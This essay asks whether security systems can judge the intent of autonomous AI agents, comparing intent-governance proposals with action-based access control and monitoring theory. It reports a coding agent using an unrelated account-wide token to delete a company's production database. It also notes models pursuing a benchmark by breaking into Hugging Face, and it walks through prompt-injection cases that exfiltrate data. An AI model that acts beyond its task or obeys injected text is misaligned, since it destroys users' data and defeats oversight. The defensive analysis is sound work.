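# Can security systems reason about the intent of autonomous software agents?

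## Why security systems started asking about intent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and uses tools to carry them out. It reads files, runs commands and sends requests to other services on a person's behalf. This requires credentials, the passwords and keys that let one piece of software act on another. Security systems have checked credentials for decades, but an agent with valid credentials can still do something nobody wanted. The security industry has begun to use the word "intent" for what credential checks miss. In *Agent Intent*, Jens Ernstberger lists the terms "intent detection", "intent-aware authorization", "intent verification" and "intent monitoring". He founded Kontext, a company in the same market, and thinks the word implies more than a product can deliver. Some writers want to govern intent through the prompts, task records and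 policies that state it. Others argue that nobody can verify intent and that a system should check only actions.

### A deletion that passed every check

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records, and in April 2026 it kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted that data. The agent (the Cursor tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a block of cloud storage. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give commands to a service, and it found one in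 a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the live production database.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane went back to a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to both companies, Railway later recovered the data (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

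Railway's account agrees on the mechanism. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the request carried valid authentication and that Railway's API executed it as it would a command from a deployment script. The token had account-wide scope, so it covered every volume in the account, including the deleted one. Immediate deletion was also intended. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's volume that disappeared on 13 April, an employee points out that the API documentation warned customers that the command permanently destroys a volume and its contents. Customers had 48 hours to restore a volume only if they deleted it through the dashboard.

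Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token's scope. Crane had made it only to add and remove custom web domains, and says that nothing warned him it could do more. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both claims have some merit. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit *where* a token works, and the list includes no plain token that allows only domain changes. The only entry he describes as having granular permissions is OAuth, a login scheme meant for third-party apps.

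### What access control asks

Access control determines who may do what to which resource in a computer system. The system identifies the party making a request, requires proof of that identity (authentication), and then looks up whether that party may perform the operation on the object (authorization). In the PocketOS case, the party was the holder of Crane's token, the operation was a deletion, and the object was a numbered volume. Each check had a definite answer, and none concerned the reason for the request.

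For most software, ignoring intent did little harm. A person who types a delete command knows why, and a deployment script follows steps that a developer wrote beforehand. An agent, as Abdelwahab puts it, works from an interpretation of a task, and the interpretation can drift. The user approves a task in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the operations. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes a resulting gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what it should do. In its example, an agent can use the same permission to read email either to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

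Security engineers had ways to narrow this gap long before language models. One is the reference monitor, a trusted component outside the program that checks every action before it takes effect. The program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the monitor, which should be small enough for people to verify. Railway's API server played a similar role. It stood between the agent and the volume and checked the token, but it had very little other information on which to base a decision.

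Another is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. A capability is a token that applies this rule by granting its holder specific operations on specific resources. A capability for Crane's purpose would have covered adding and removing domains on his own services. If the agent had held only that token, its deletion request would have failed, whatever it was trying to achieve.

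That is a strong argument for old-fashioned permissions, but some jobs require the dangerous permission. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that needed permission to alter the files it destroyed. Narrow permissions are also less convenient. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, recommends least privilege but lists as an open research question how to grant and revoke permissions as an agent's needs change during a task.

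Shi and colleagues prove that no general method can inspect an agent beforehand and certify that it will never break its rules. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether any given agent will ever take a forbidden action. We could then build an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and issues a forbidden delete command if and only if that program finishes. Checking the agent would tell us whether the program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure solves in every case, so the checker cannot exist. Shi and colleagues conclude that static permissions cannot govern agents, but their proof shows only that forbidden actions cannot always be predicted. A reference monitor does not rely on prediction, because it blocks a forbidden action when the agent attempts it. However, it allows any action its rules permit, and Railway's rules permitted the deletion.

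The PocketOS incident involved no attacker. The other common cause of permitted but unwanted actions is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. A Frontier Model Forum brief gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The brief also counts malicious text typed by the user as prompt injection. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, with no firm line between them. An email agent has permission to read the inbox and send mail, so these actions also pass every permission check. One defence is to withhold a permission, for example by allowing outgoing mail only to approved addresses. But if the agent has to write to strangers,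 the security system can receive two identical requests to send a message, one that serves the user and one that serves the attacker, and it is natural to say that they differ in intent.

### Three things called intent

The word covers at least three different things, and the deletion pulls them apart.

User intent is what the person who gave the task wanted, including what they left unsaid. Crane wanted the staging task done without losing his customers' data, a condition people rarely think to state.

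Stated intent is intent recorded where others can inspect it, such as in a prompt, a task record, a policy or a signed mandate. At PocketOS it consisted of the task and some standing rules. One rule, which Crane quotes from the agent's later explanation, forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover the deletion, which was made through a request to Railway's API. Any programmer can see what the rule was for, but a system that compares actions with the text would have to infer it.

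Agent intention is the aim that explains why an agent chose its actions, whether or not anyone stated it. Here, the agent was most likely trying to repair the credential mismatch and deleted the volume because it thought only staging used it. The evidence for this is thin. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what has become known as its confession, saying it had "guessed" that the deletion would stay within staging. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The explanation may be accurate, or it may be the kind of response that an angry customer's question tends to produce.

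The deletion plainly went against the user's intent. Whether it broke the stated rules depends on how broadly one reads a sentence about git. If the agent's explanation is right, the deletion was consistent with the agent's own intention, which was to get staging to work, so a system looking for malice would have found none.

Writers on agent security use words like "intent" and "intention" inconsistently, which makes some of their disagreements look larger than they are and others smaller. Shi and colleagues define intention as the sequence of plans that an agent generates, so they mean the steps and not the aim behind them. Ernstberger distinguishes between what the human meant, what the configuration assigns to the agent, how the model explains its next step, and what a series of actions appears to imply.

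Most of the remedies that followed the deletion do not require reasoning about intent. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those made through the API, whatever the reason for the request. Crane wants tokens limited by operation and backups stored apart from the data. He also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. This step does check user intent, because a person must say whether they want the volume deleted before it happens.

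### Whether anyone can observe an aim

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as boilers and aircraft, has an exact term for the difficulty. A system is observable if someone who sees its outputs, and knows its inputs, can work out its hidden state. Take a closed tank with a small hole at the bottom. The outflow *q* grows with the square root of the water level *h*:

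*q* = *k*√*h*

where *k* depends on the size of the hole. Turned round, this gives *h* = (*q*/*k*)². If *k* is 3, with the level in metres and the flow in litres per minute, then an outflow of 6 litres per minute means that the water stands 4 metres high. No other level produces that flow, so nobody needs to open the tank.

Suppose two clean-up programs both delete every file older than a year, one to save on storage and the other to get rid of evidence before an audit. They issue the same commands on every run, so an investigator can't tell from the commands which program has which aim, however long they watch. Similarly, Ernstberger points out that the same external action by an agent can come from many different model states, prompts and plans.

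Real agents with different aims seldom behave identically in every situation. An agent trying to repair staging and an agent trying to ruin PocketOS would have sent Railway the same deletion request. If Railway had replied that the volume held production data, the two would probably have acted differently, since only the saboteur had a reason to continue. A longer record or a well-chosen test can therefore rule out some aims. Experiments have to determine how many, and there is no equation like the tank's that links an agent's aim to its actions.

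### What a usable measure needs

Security systems often rely on estimates. A spam filter, for example, is never certain what is spam, so an imperfect measure of intent could still be useful. A reasonable test is that a security system can use a quantity if it has a definition, a way to measure it, a known error rate and a decision that depends on it. This test was devised to compare the proposals about intent and doesn't come from a standard. Token scope meets all four criteria, but checking it allowed the deletion, so a quantity can pass the test and still not be enough to rely on.

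The definition has to be precise enough that two people looking at the same case would agree on what they are measuring. "The operations that the task record lists" is precise enough, but "the agent's intent" is too vague.

Measurement has to use signals that reach the system before it decides. This is difficult because, as Ernstberger observes, context can be lost at every step as a request passes from a person to an agent, then to a tool, then to another company's service. Railway's server received a token, an operation and a volume number, but not Crane's task or his rules. Even a perfect method for comparing actions with stated intent would have had no stated intent to use at the server where the deletion took place.

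A checker has two error rates, one for misses and one for false alarms, and when bad actions are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests a day and 10 of them are misdirected. A checker that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good requests raises about 1,000 false alarms a day to catch at most 10 real cases. Asking the user has an error rate too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through confirmations without reading them, in which case the click is no evidence of what they wanted.

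Finally, the system has to act differently when the value changes. It might refuse the request, issue a narrower credential, switch the session to read-only or wait for a person. A score that is only logged may help investigators afterwards, but at PocketOS they would have seen it only after the nine seconds had passed.

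## The case that an agent's intent is stated in its artifacts and can be governed

Railway's server received neither Crane's task nor his rules, but both existed in writing. *Intent as a Security Boundary*, by Puneet Bhatnagar, bases its argument on written instructions like these. Bhatnagar has spent nearly two decades running identity programmes, the systems that decide who in a large company can use what. He writes that a person's intent is inside their head, so engineers reasonably built access systems that ignore it. But an agent runs on text, which includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a workflow definition, a task objective and whatever instructions reach it along the way. Software can compare that text with what the agent does and block a mismatch.

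Bhatnagar also lists the agent's sequence of API calls as an expression of its intent. This item fits poorly with the others because a call is an action, and its aim has to be inferred.

He wants security systems to check why an agent is taking an action and whether the scope of its actions matches the scope of its task. Written instructions help a great deal with comparing scope. They help less with finding the reason, since a prompt records what someone told the agent to do, and the agent may act for some other reason. So the argument shows that security systems can check stated intent, but not that they can check the agent's own intention or the part of user intent that nobody wrote down.

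### Registered intent, declared intent and executed scope

Prompt injection seems to be a serious problem for this view, because attackers who can add to the agent's instructions can rewrite the text that is supposed to state its intent. Bhatnagar replies that this objection holds for only one of three layers.

- **Registered intent** is the purpose and scope that an organisation approved for a workflow before it ran. It sits in a registry, and a malicious email can't change it. The attacker would have to compromise the registration system, which Bhatnagar considers a different and harder attack.
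- **Declared intent** is what the agent's instructions say it is doing while it runs. Prompt injection corrupts this layer.
- **Executed scope** is what the agent actually touched: the systems it opened, the data it read or wrote, the calls it made.

A procurement agent might be registered to read supplier catalogues and raise purchase orders. Hidden text in an invoice could then instruct it to look up staff salaries as well. Its instructions would now include a task that isn't in the registry, and the logs would show whether it opened the HR system. Bhatnagar thinks prompt injection is the best argument for governing intent, because without a registered baseline nobody could see that the instructions had changed.

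Security engineers normally use "blast radius" for the damage a compromised account or component could do. Bhatnagar defines it instead as the difference between declared and executed scope, and says a system can measure this difference while the agent is running. A small example shows that this definition misses the attack he is most concerned about.

### Three cases worked through

Suppose a company registers a workflow that summarises customer accounts. Let *R* be the set of registered operations:

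*R* = {read customer record, read support ticket, write spreadsheet}

Let *D* be the operations that the agent's current instructions call for, and *E* the operations it carries out. Bhatnagar's blast radius is *E* − *D*, the operations in *E* that aren't in *D*. It doesn't count operations in *D* that the agent never carries out, because an agent that does less than it was allowed to do is rarely a security problem.

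In normal work, a manager asks for a summary of one customer's account. The agent reads the customer's record and a dozen tickets, then writes a spreadsheet. *D* and *E* both equal *R*.

In the prompt injection, one of the tickets contains a hidden instruction to email the customer's details to an outside address. The agent treats the instruction as part of its task and sends the email. "Send external email" is now in both *D* and *E*, but not in *R*.

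The bulk export adapts an example from Bhatnagar, in which an agent with read access to a customer database copies every record into a spreadsheet. Suppose there are 40,000 records. The agent's instructions still require the same three kinds of operation, and it performs no others.

| Case | *D* − *R* | *E* − *D* (blast radius) | *E* − *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | empty | empty | empty |
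| Prompt injection | send external email | empty | send external email |
| Bulk export | empty | empty | empty |

The injection has a blast radius of zero, although customer data has left the company. The agent followed its instructions, which the attacker had changed. Comparing either *D* or *E* with the registry shows the problem.

*E* − *R* is the more dependable of those two comparisons because it doesn't depend on how one reads the declared layer. Bhatnagar describes injection in two ways. In one passage it corrupts the declared intent, and in another the declared task continues while the agent works towards something else. Which description applies depends on which text counts as the declaration. The identity security company Silverfort, in *AI agent intent, explained* (2026), takes it to be the purpose that the agent's builder wrote into its configuration, and stresses that this purpose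 is "declared, not verified". A malicious ticket doesn't rewrite a configuration file, so on Silverfort's reading *D* doesn't change and the email appears in *E* − *D*, while it appears in *E* − *R* on either reading.

*E* − *R* is also easier to compute than *D* because it takes an approved list and a log. To find *D*, someone has to work out what the agent's current instructions are from a long conversation full of documents and tool outputs. Knowing *D* would still help an investigator tell whether the agent's instructions had changed or the agent had departed from them.

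The bulk export goes undetected because its row is identical to the row for normal work: a set records whether an operation happened, but not how often. The company could add a volume limit to the registration, say 50 customer records per run, which the export of 40,000 would exceed. A patient attacker could still take all the records in 800 runs of 50. The company could instead register a narrower purpose, which allows the agent to read only the record of the customer named in the request. Reading even one other customer's record would then fall outside *R* and raise an alarm.

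Both restrictions have drawbacks. An employee preparing an annual review may need all 40,000 records, and the agent would have to stop and ask. Somebody also has to think of the limit beforehand. A human reviewer who saw the word "summary" in the registration would find a 40,000-row copy odd even without a limit, but that requires judging what the word means, which set subtraction can't do. Whether software can make such judgements reliably is an empirical question.

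### Scope binding, drift detection and purpose expiry

Bhatnagar proposes three mechanisms for enforcing intent. In one, scope binding, the organisation restricts an agent's authority at registration to what its task requires. The summary agent would receive credentials only for its three operations, so its email to the attacker would fail even if nobody noticed the injection. This is least privilege applied to each task, and Bhatnagar himself calls it "task-scoped token issuance taken seriously".

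Drift detection monitors the agent as it works. The system models the sequence of actions likely to follow from the declared objective and treats a large statistical departure from that sequence as a security event. This is meant to catch failures that develop slowly. In a long session, an agent may read dozens of documents, some containing planted instructions that each push it slightly off course. Bhatnagar argues that a reviewer who later reads the log may find no single wrong step, even though the agent ended up far from its purpose.

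Drift detection might catch the bulk export, since 40,000 reads look nothing like a summary. But the expected sequence has to come from earlier runs or from someone's estimate of what a summary involves. Bhatnagar also measures drift from the *declared* objective, which is the layer an attacker can change. The registered purpose would be a safer reference point, for the same reason that *E* − *R* is safer than *E* − *D*.

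Under purpose expiry, authority ends when the task is complete, even if the session is still open and the token hasn't timed out. The PocketOS deletion would have failed if Crane's token had lapsed at the end of the domain work. But it can be hard to tell when a purpose has been fulfilled. Paying an invoice has a clear end, but "keep an eye on our cloud costs" doesn't. And if the system relies on the agent to report that it has finished, a misdirected agent can keep its authority by never reporting.

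Bhatnagar admits that no product fully solves any of the three and that it would be inaccurate to call them deployed capabilities, but he considers them tractable engineering problems. His claim that intent can be governed is therefore about what engineers could build, and he gives no error rates.

### Whether existing access control already does this

Experienced security engineers tend to answer that attribute-based access control and Zero Trust already provide all this. Bhatnagar calls this a fair challenge.

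Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define attribute-based access control as a method in which a system decides on a request by checking attributes of the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the circumstances against a policy. A hospital might let a nurse open a patient's record if she works on that patient's ward and is on shift. Zero Trust is a broader approach to network security in which a system doesn't trust users or devices just because they are already inside the company's network, and keeps re-evaluating whether to trust each one.

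Bhatnagar replies that attribute-based control evaluates one request at one moment, while intent governance evaluates the whole course of a task against its objective. He says Zero Trust treats any action by an authenticated identity with valid permissions as permissible within its scope. By his account, the bulk export would "pass every Zero Trust check" because it had a valid token and used permitted operations.

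The reply about attributes is only partly right. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control*, a page from the US standards agency, allows an attribute to be a characteristic of anything that can be defined and given a value. The registered purpose of a task qualifies, and so does the number of records an agent has read so far. A policy could permit a read only if the purpose is "account summary" and the agent has read fewer than 50 records in this run. The system would check the policy at each request and stop the export at the 51st record. A decision about a single request can therefore take account of the agent's earlier actions, provided that something keeps count of them.

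The claim about Zero Trust is weaker still. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guide to the subject, calls for granting only the least privileges needed to complete a task and for monitoring as long as access lasts. It also allows policies to use measured deviations from a user's usual behaviour. It distinguishes "singular" algorithms, which judge each request by itself, from "contextual" ones, which consider the requester's recent history. In its example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and a contextual algorithm may send an alert if the number suddenly exceeds 100. Bhatnagar's bulk export example is the same except for the choice of database. One of the guide's designs also closes the connection when the workflow is complete, which is a counterpart to purpose expiry.

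Bhatnagar's description does fit singular algorithms, which Rose and colleagues warn can miss an attack that stays within someone's allowed role. They recommend contextual algorithms but acknowledge that a company's infrastructure may not support them. So Bhatnagar may well be describing what many companies have installed, even though he is wrong about what Zero Trust includes.

Parts of his proposal are much older than that. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, proposed switching permissions on and off as a task progresses. In the classical model, the set of permissions *P* is built from subjects *S*, objects *O* and actions *A*:

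*P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A*

Each permission is a triple, such as (summary agent, customer records, read). Thomas and Sandhu added two more components:

*P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A* × *U* × *AS*

*U* sets how often and for how long the permission may be used, and *AS* is the authorization step, the approval within a task that the permission belongs to. The summary agent's entry might become (summary agent, customer records, read, 50 uses, approval of this week's summary). Each read lowers the count, and when the count runs out or the approval lapses, the agent can no longer read the records. The model thus combines scope binding, a volume limit and a form of purpose expiry. Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* later generalised access control to include checks that continue while a resource is in use.

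Bhatnagar adds a different baseline, the agent's registered purpose. The human resources alert compares an employee with their own past, but a new agent has no past, and the past of an agent that does a different job every day reveals little. A registered purpose gives the system something to compare against from the first run. It can also help the system recognise unusual behaviour as legitimate. If a manager asks an employee to audit every staff file, the work will set off the history-based alert, but a system with the audit on record could let it continue. This advantage depends on tasks existing in writing, as Bhatnagar says.

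Thomas and Sandhu's older work addresses workflows whose steps and approvals an organisation can model in advance. But an agent chooses its own steps, so whoever registers its scope has to predict which operations it will need. If they allow too few, legitimate work fails, and if they allow too many, an attacker can do more.

### Forrester's five layers

Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Forrester, agrees that security teams must deal with intent but denies that they can find it in the instructions. In *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security*, Pollard (2026) writes that "a prompt is not intent." He defines agentic intent as the relationship between an assigned objective, its constraints and the path of actions that an agent selects over time. Because the user sets the objective but the agent chooses how to pursue it, the agent can complete its task and still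 violate policy at every step. Pollard considers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models were pursuing a benchmark objective, an example of this.

He divides intent into five layers. Maker intent is what the developer designed the agent to do, and organisational intent is why the company deployed it. Role intent is what a given user or function should be allowed to request. User intent is what the person is trying to accomplish, and agent intent is the path of actions the agent selected. In the PocketOS incident, Cursor had built a tool for writing code, and PocketOS was using it for software development. A developer could reasonably ask it for changes in staging, and the request was for a routine task there. Those four layers were compatible with one another, and the only problem was the agent's path, which included deleting a storage volume.

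Bhatnagar's layers are places to look for evidence (a registry, a set of instructions, a log), while most of Pollard's are parties whose purposes may conflict. A sales department may want an agent to read every customer record when the legal department doesn't, and the set example didn't address who decides what goes into *R*. According to Silverfort, Gartner, another research firm, lists confusion over whose intent applies (the agent's owner's, the IT department's or the end user's) as the first obstacle to adopting such systems. Gartner's definition, which Silverfort quotes in *Our 3 takeaways from the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Digital Identity* (2026), starts from the user's captured or inferred intent, whereas Silverfort's product starts from what the builder wrote.

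Pollard's "agent intent" is a path of actions, so it isn't an aim either. A log can record that path, which makes this layer closer to Bhatnagar's executed scope than to the agent's intention. To learn what the agent was trying to do, Pollard would have security teams examine its reasoning as well. The larger problem with his definition is that a server can't check a relationship between an objective, its constraints and a path until someone specifies which relationships are acceptable.

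### Apelblat's access-and-behaviour policy

Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security company Token Security, says in the Help Net Security interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that a purpose such as "help the sales team" is too broad to secure. He says the organisation has to translate it into an "access-and-behavior policy" that specifies which systems the agent may access, what kinds of action it may take, what may trigger them, how much it may do alone and whom it must ask when a request falls outside those limits. A sales agent's policy might let it read customer records and draft emails whenever a salesperson asks, require approval before it sends anything and deny it access to billing. If a user then asks it to change an invoice, the system blocks the request, sends it to a person or restricts the agent to fewer tools.

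Apelblat, in *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, adds a good practical reason to write purposes down. Nobody can meaningfully review thousands of low-level permissions, but a compliance team can judge whether an agent should be doing a certain class of work. His argument that permissions need intent to tell agents apart is less convincing. In his example, two agents use the same cloud service, one authorised to observe and the other to change things, and without intent both can end up with the same broad access. But a read-only credential separates them, because observing and changing are different operations.

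His most instructive example is a support desk staffed by several agents. Someone files a ticket claiming to be locked out of an administrator account and asking for new credentials. An intake agent extracts the account number and passes the job to another agent, which is allowed to reset any customer's credentials. Nobody checks whether the sender has any right to that account. In the notation above, "reset credentials" belongs to *R*, *D* and *E*, so every set difference is empty, as in the bulk export.

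According to Apelblat, the limit to one customer existed only as ordinary language passed between agents, and no policy enforced it. The remedy is a rule that people can reset only accounts they are entitled to manage. Applying this rule requires proof of who sent the ticket, but no judgment about what any of the agents meant to do. Once an organisation has turned intent into policy in this way, the system checks whether actions follow the rule. The purpose explains why the rule exists and helps reviewers notice when a rule is missing.

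### Commercial interests

Most of these writers work for firms that gain if "intent" becomes a category of security spending. On 18 March, Token Security (2026) announced "intent-based AI agent security", which it said customers could immediately use to enforce permissions aligned with an agent's intent and constrain actions outside it. Silverfort sells a system that compares agents' actions with their declared intent. Forrester reserves its full report on intent for clients. Ping Identity's *Your Security Was Built for People, Not Machines* uses an earlier Forrester report on securing agents to promote the company's identity business. Bhatnagar's essay advertises no product but promotes his own framework.

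This is a reason to want evidence for the product claims, though it does not make the arguments wrong. Silverfort reports that Gartner rates intent-based access control as "embryonic", with less than 1 per cent market penetration. That rating is more consistent with Bhatnagar's admission than with Token Security's announcement.

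## The case for judging actions and leaving intent out

Apelblat's support desk lacked a rule on who may reset an account, and a system can apply such a rule without judging what anyone meant. Some writers think all agent security should work this way, checking what an agent does and no longer claiming to verify what its user wanted. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) call "verified intent" a category error, because "verified" implies a certainty that no check on intent can provide. Their position paper, from the University of Southern California, offers arguments but no experiments.

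### Why nobody can confirm a match with user intent

The argument concerns the moment after an agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an assistant agent renting a flat for its user is allowed to pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send the documents the application requires. A checker can test whether the payment is within the limit. It can also try to determine whether the user would want to pay this deposit on this flat.

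Anyone can check later whether the payment was within the limit. Whether it matched the user's wishes depends on the user's state of mind at the time, which nobody can observe. The system can collect feedback, but people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. A user who comes to love the flat may approve of a deposit they would have objected to on the day, and one with noisy neighbours may complain even though the agent did what they wanted.

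Bhatia and Neuman also argue that intent has no formal definition, so a checker has nothing definite to check against. They don't base this on Rice's theorem, the result about undecidable program properties that Shi and colleagues cite. This argument fits badly with their other one, because they want systems to estimate what the user wanted, and there would be nothing to estimate if there were no fact about it. They need to claim only that the fact exists and nobody can confirm it. Even that seems too strong for easy cases, since Crane plainly did not want his customers' data deleted. The argument is stronger where a reasonable person could have wanted either outcome.

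They also object to the name of Verifiable Intent, an open standard from Mastercard and Google. They consider its cryptography sound but worry that the name will make auditors and users think the harder problem is solved.

### The calibration paradox

A system that can't verify a user's intent might still estimate how likely an action is to match it. Such a score is calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the actions scored 0.9 are what the user wanted. Checking this requires counting the matches, but Bhatia and Neuman point out that developers can count only the actions users accept, and acceptance also depends on how much users notice and tolerate. They call this the calibration paradox.

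A little algebra shows how far off the count can be. Let *p* be the true share of actions that match what users wanted, and let *t* be the share of mismatches that users accept anyway. If users never reject an action that does match, the share they accept is

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*t*

Suppose users accept 90 per cent of the actions that a system scores at 0.9. If they reject every mismatch, *p* is 0.9 and the score is accurate. If they accept half of the mismatches, *p* is only 0.8, and if they accept four in five, it is 0.5. The acceptance rate is the same in all three cases, so the developer needs *t* to tell them apart, and measuring *t* requires knowing which of the accepted actions were mismatches.

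This problem is serious but perhaps not hopeless. Bhatia and Neuman say only that the ground truth "may be permanently out of reach". A company could question users in detail about a sample of accepted actions, or ask people what they want before the agent acts, so that the outcome can't influence their answer. Researchers can also write test tasks that specify in advance what the user wants. Each method has its own errors, and an error rate from test tasks may not hold for real work.

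### A score beside the rules

Their remedy is to report a pass or fail on the rules, such as the deposit limit, separately from an intent-fidelity score, which the system labels as an estimate. They anticipate the objection that a score nobody can validate is hardly worth reporting, and answer that it at least shows users an uncertainty that the word "verified" hides.

At some point the system has to turn the score into a decision, and Bhatia and Neuman would set the threshold mainly by how reversible the action is. They give no formula, but a standard cost calculation shows the reasoning. Let *p* now be the probability that a given action matches what the user wanted, *L* the loss if the system allows a mismatch, and *B* the cost of stopping an action the user did want. Allowing the action is the better bet when (1 − *p*)*L* is smaller than *pB*, which means

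*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

The threshold is 0.5 if a mistake can be undone and does about as much harm as an unnecessary stop, and it rises to 0.99 if the harm is permanent and 99 times that of an unnecessary stop.

Under this formula, reversibility also seems too narrow a basis. A misjudged thank-you note does little harm, even though nobody can unsend it. Taking a shop's website offline for an hour is easy to reverse but may lose the shop a lot of sales. Shi and colleagues treat irreversibility as one of three factors in risk, which seems closer to right, although Bhatia and Neuman have a reason for putting it first, since it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. Reversibility can also be hard to establish. At Railway it depended on whether the request came through the dashboard or the API, so a checker could not have determined which threshold to use if its only information was that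 the agent was trying to delete a volume.

If the score is uncalibrated, a threshold of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that 99 per cent of the allowed actions are wanted. Bhatia and Neuman accept this and treat the threshold as a design decision that has to allow for human behaviour, since users learn to click through confirmations if it is set too high.

The score is also hard to pass between agents. When the user's assistant hands part of the job to a letting agency's agent, it can attach the score to the request, but the agency's agent doesn't see the conversation that produced it. That agent can trust the score blindly or try to rebuild it without the evidence. The assistant could send the evidence as well, but that would compromise the user's privacy. Bhatia and Neuman propose that the assistant either send a protected summary of the evidence, if anyone can devise one, or drop the score. They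 present the difficulty as a conjecture and have not proved that it is insoluble.

Bhatia and Neuman's title refers to a different worry, about what happens after a correct refusal. In the rental example, the agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly detects that this exceeds the permission and stops the process, but the user loses both the deposit and the flat. A person dealing with the agency directly could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the intrusion. Bhatia and Neuman want each capability to carry instructions for undoing its effects, such as releasing money the system has set aside. Where nothing can undo the loss, they want the system to ask the user before it stops, since the monitor can't determine which loss the user would rather bear.

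### Safety and correctness

Ernstberger reaches a similar position from engineering. He distinguishes correctness, which is whether the agent did the right thing, from safety, which is whether its next action may run now. If a user tells a coding agent to "clean up this repository", meaning a project's collection of code, the agent might remove generated files, delete unused code or reorganise the whole project. The correct choice depends on what the user meant. An organisation that could specify every correct step beforehand wouldn't need an agent to work out the steps, so Ernstberger doesn't expect a security system to judge correctness in general. But the system can stop the agent from writing outside its workspace, whatever the user meant.

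The signals he would use are ones that a system can record before the action runs. They include the sensitivity of the resource, how much the credential permits and for how long, where data came from and where it is going, and which requests the system has already refused. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. For the others he proposes three ways of scoring risk:

- **Behaviour analytics** compares an agent with its own past or with similar agents. It works poorly for a new agent with no history.
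- **Taint analysis** traces whether untrusted text, such as an incoming email, influenced a sensitive action. It needs no history, but it catches only attacks that follow such a path.
- **Sequence analysis** looks for a series of permitted steps that is heading towards a dangerous state. Its quality depends on how finely the system describes the steps.

Ernstberger's main example, the PocketOS deletion, shows why he wants more than one kind of analysis. Taint analysis would probably have found nothing, since no outsider had planted any text. Sequence analysis would have had more evidence to examine, but only in a checker close to the agent, because Railway's server received only the last step.

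Ernstberger would also let a second language model review doubtful cases, but he wouldn't have it decide every call, because it has to interpret the same ambiguous task as the agent. He argues from the kinds of signal involved that safety is easier to judge than intent, but he gives no error rates for any of these methods.

### What a monitor can distinguish

There is also a mathematical argument for leaving intent out. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a system can enforce by watching a program run and halting it before it breaks a rule. He represents one run of the program as a sequence of steps, σ, and all the runs it could produce as a set, Π. A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if it has the form

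for every σ in Π, *Q*(σ) is true

where *Q* is a test on a single run. Two further conditions apply. If the steps so far fail the test, no later step may redeem them, because the monitor can't wait to find out whether it will come. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties. This is a technical term for rules that say some bad thing never happens, and it shouldn't be confused with Ernstberger's broader use of "safety".

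One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether a read has occurred. It allows sending until the first read, and after that it halts the program at any attempt to send. The rule depends on the program's earlier steps, and Basin (2012) likewise includes history-based access policies among those a monitor can enforce. The limit of 50 customer records per run is also a policy of this kind.

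Schneider doesn't discuss motives, but if two agents produce the same sequence σ, then *Q*(σ) has the same value for both, and the monitor must treat them alike whatever their motives. For example, if one program deletes old files to save storage and another produces the same sequence to destroy evidence, either both pass or both fail. Monitors that can insert or suppress steps, as well as halt the program, can enforce some additional policies, but they also decide from what they observe.

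Schneider's treatment of information flow is even more relevant to intent. Suppose an agent that knows a secret sends the message "meeting at three". The message leaks the secret if the agent would have named a different time had the secret been different. A single run can't show this, so Schneider concludes that a monitor can't enforce exactly the policy that no information leaks. An agent's aim presents a similar problem, because a well-meaning agent and a saboteur may differ only in how they would have reacted to a warning they never received.

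The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check. Forbidding all messages after a file read prevents this kind of leak but also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that the extreme case is a policy that allows nothing. The no-sending rule is nearly that extreme for an email agent, which has to read the inbox before it can answer anything.

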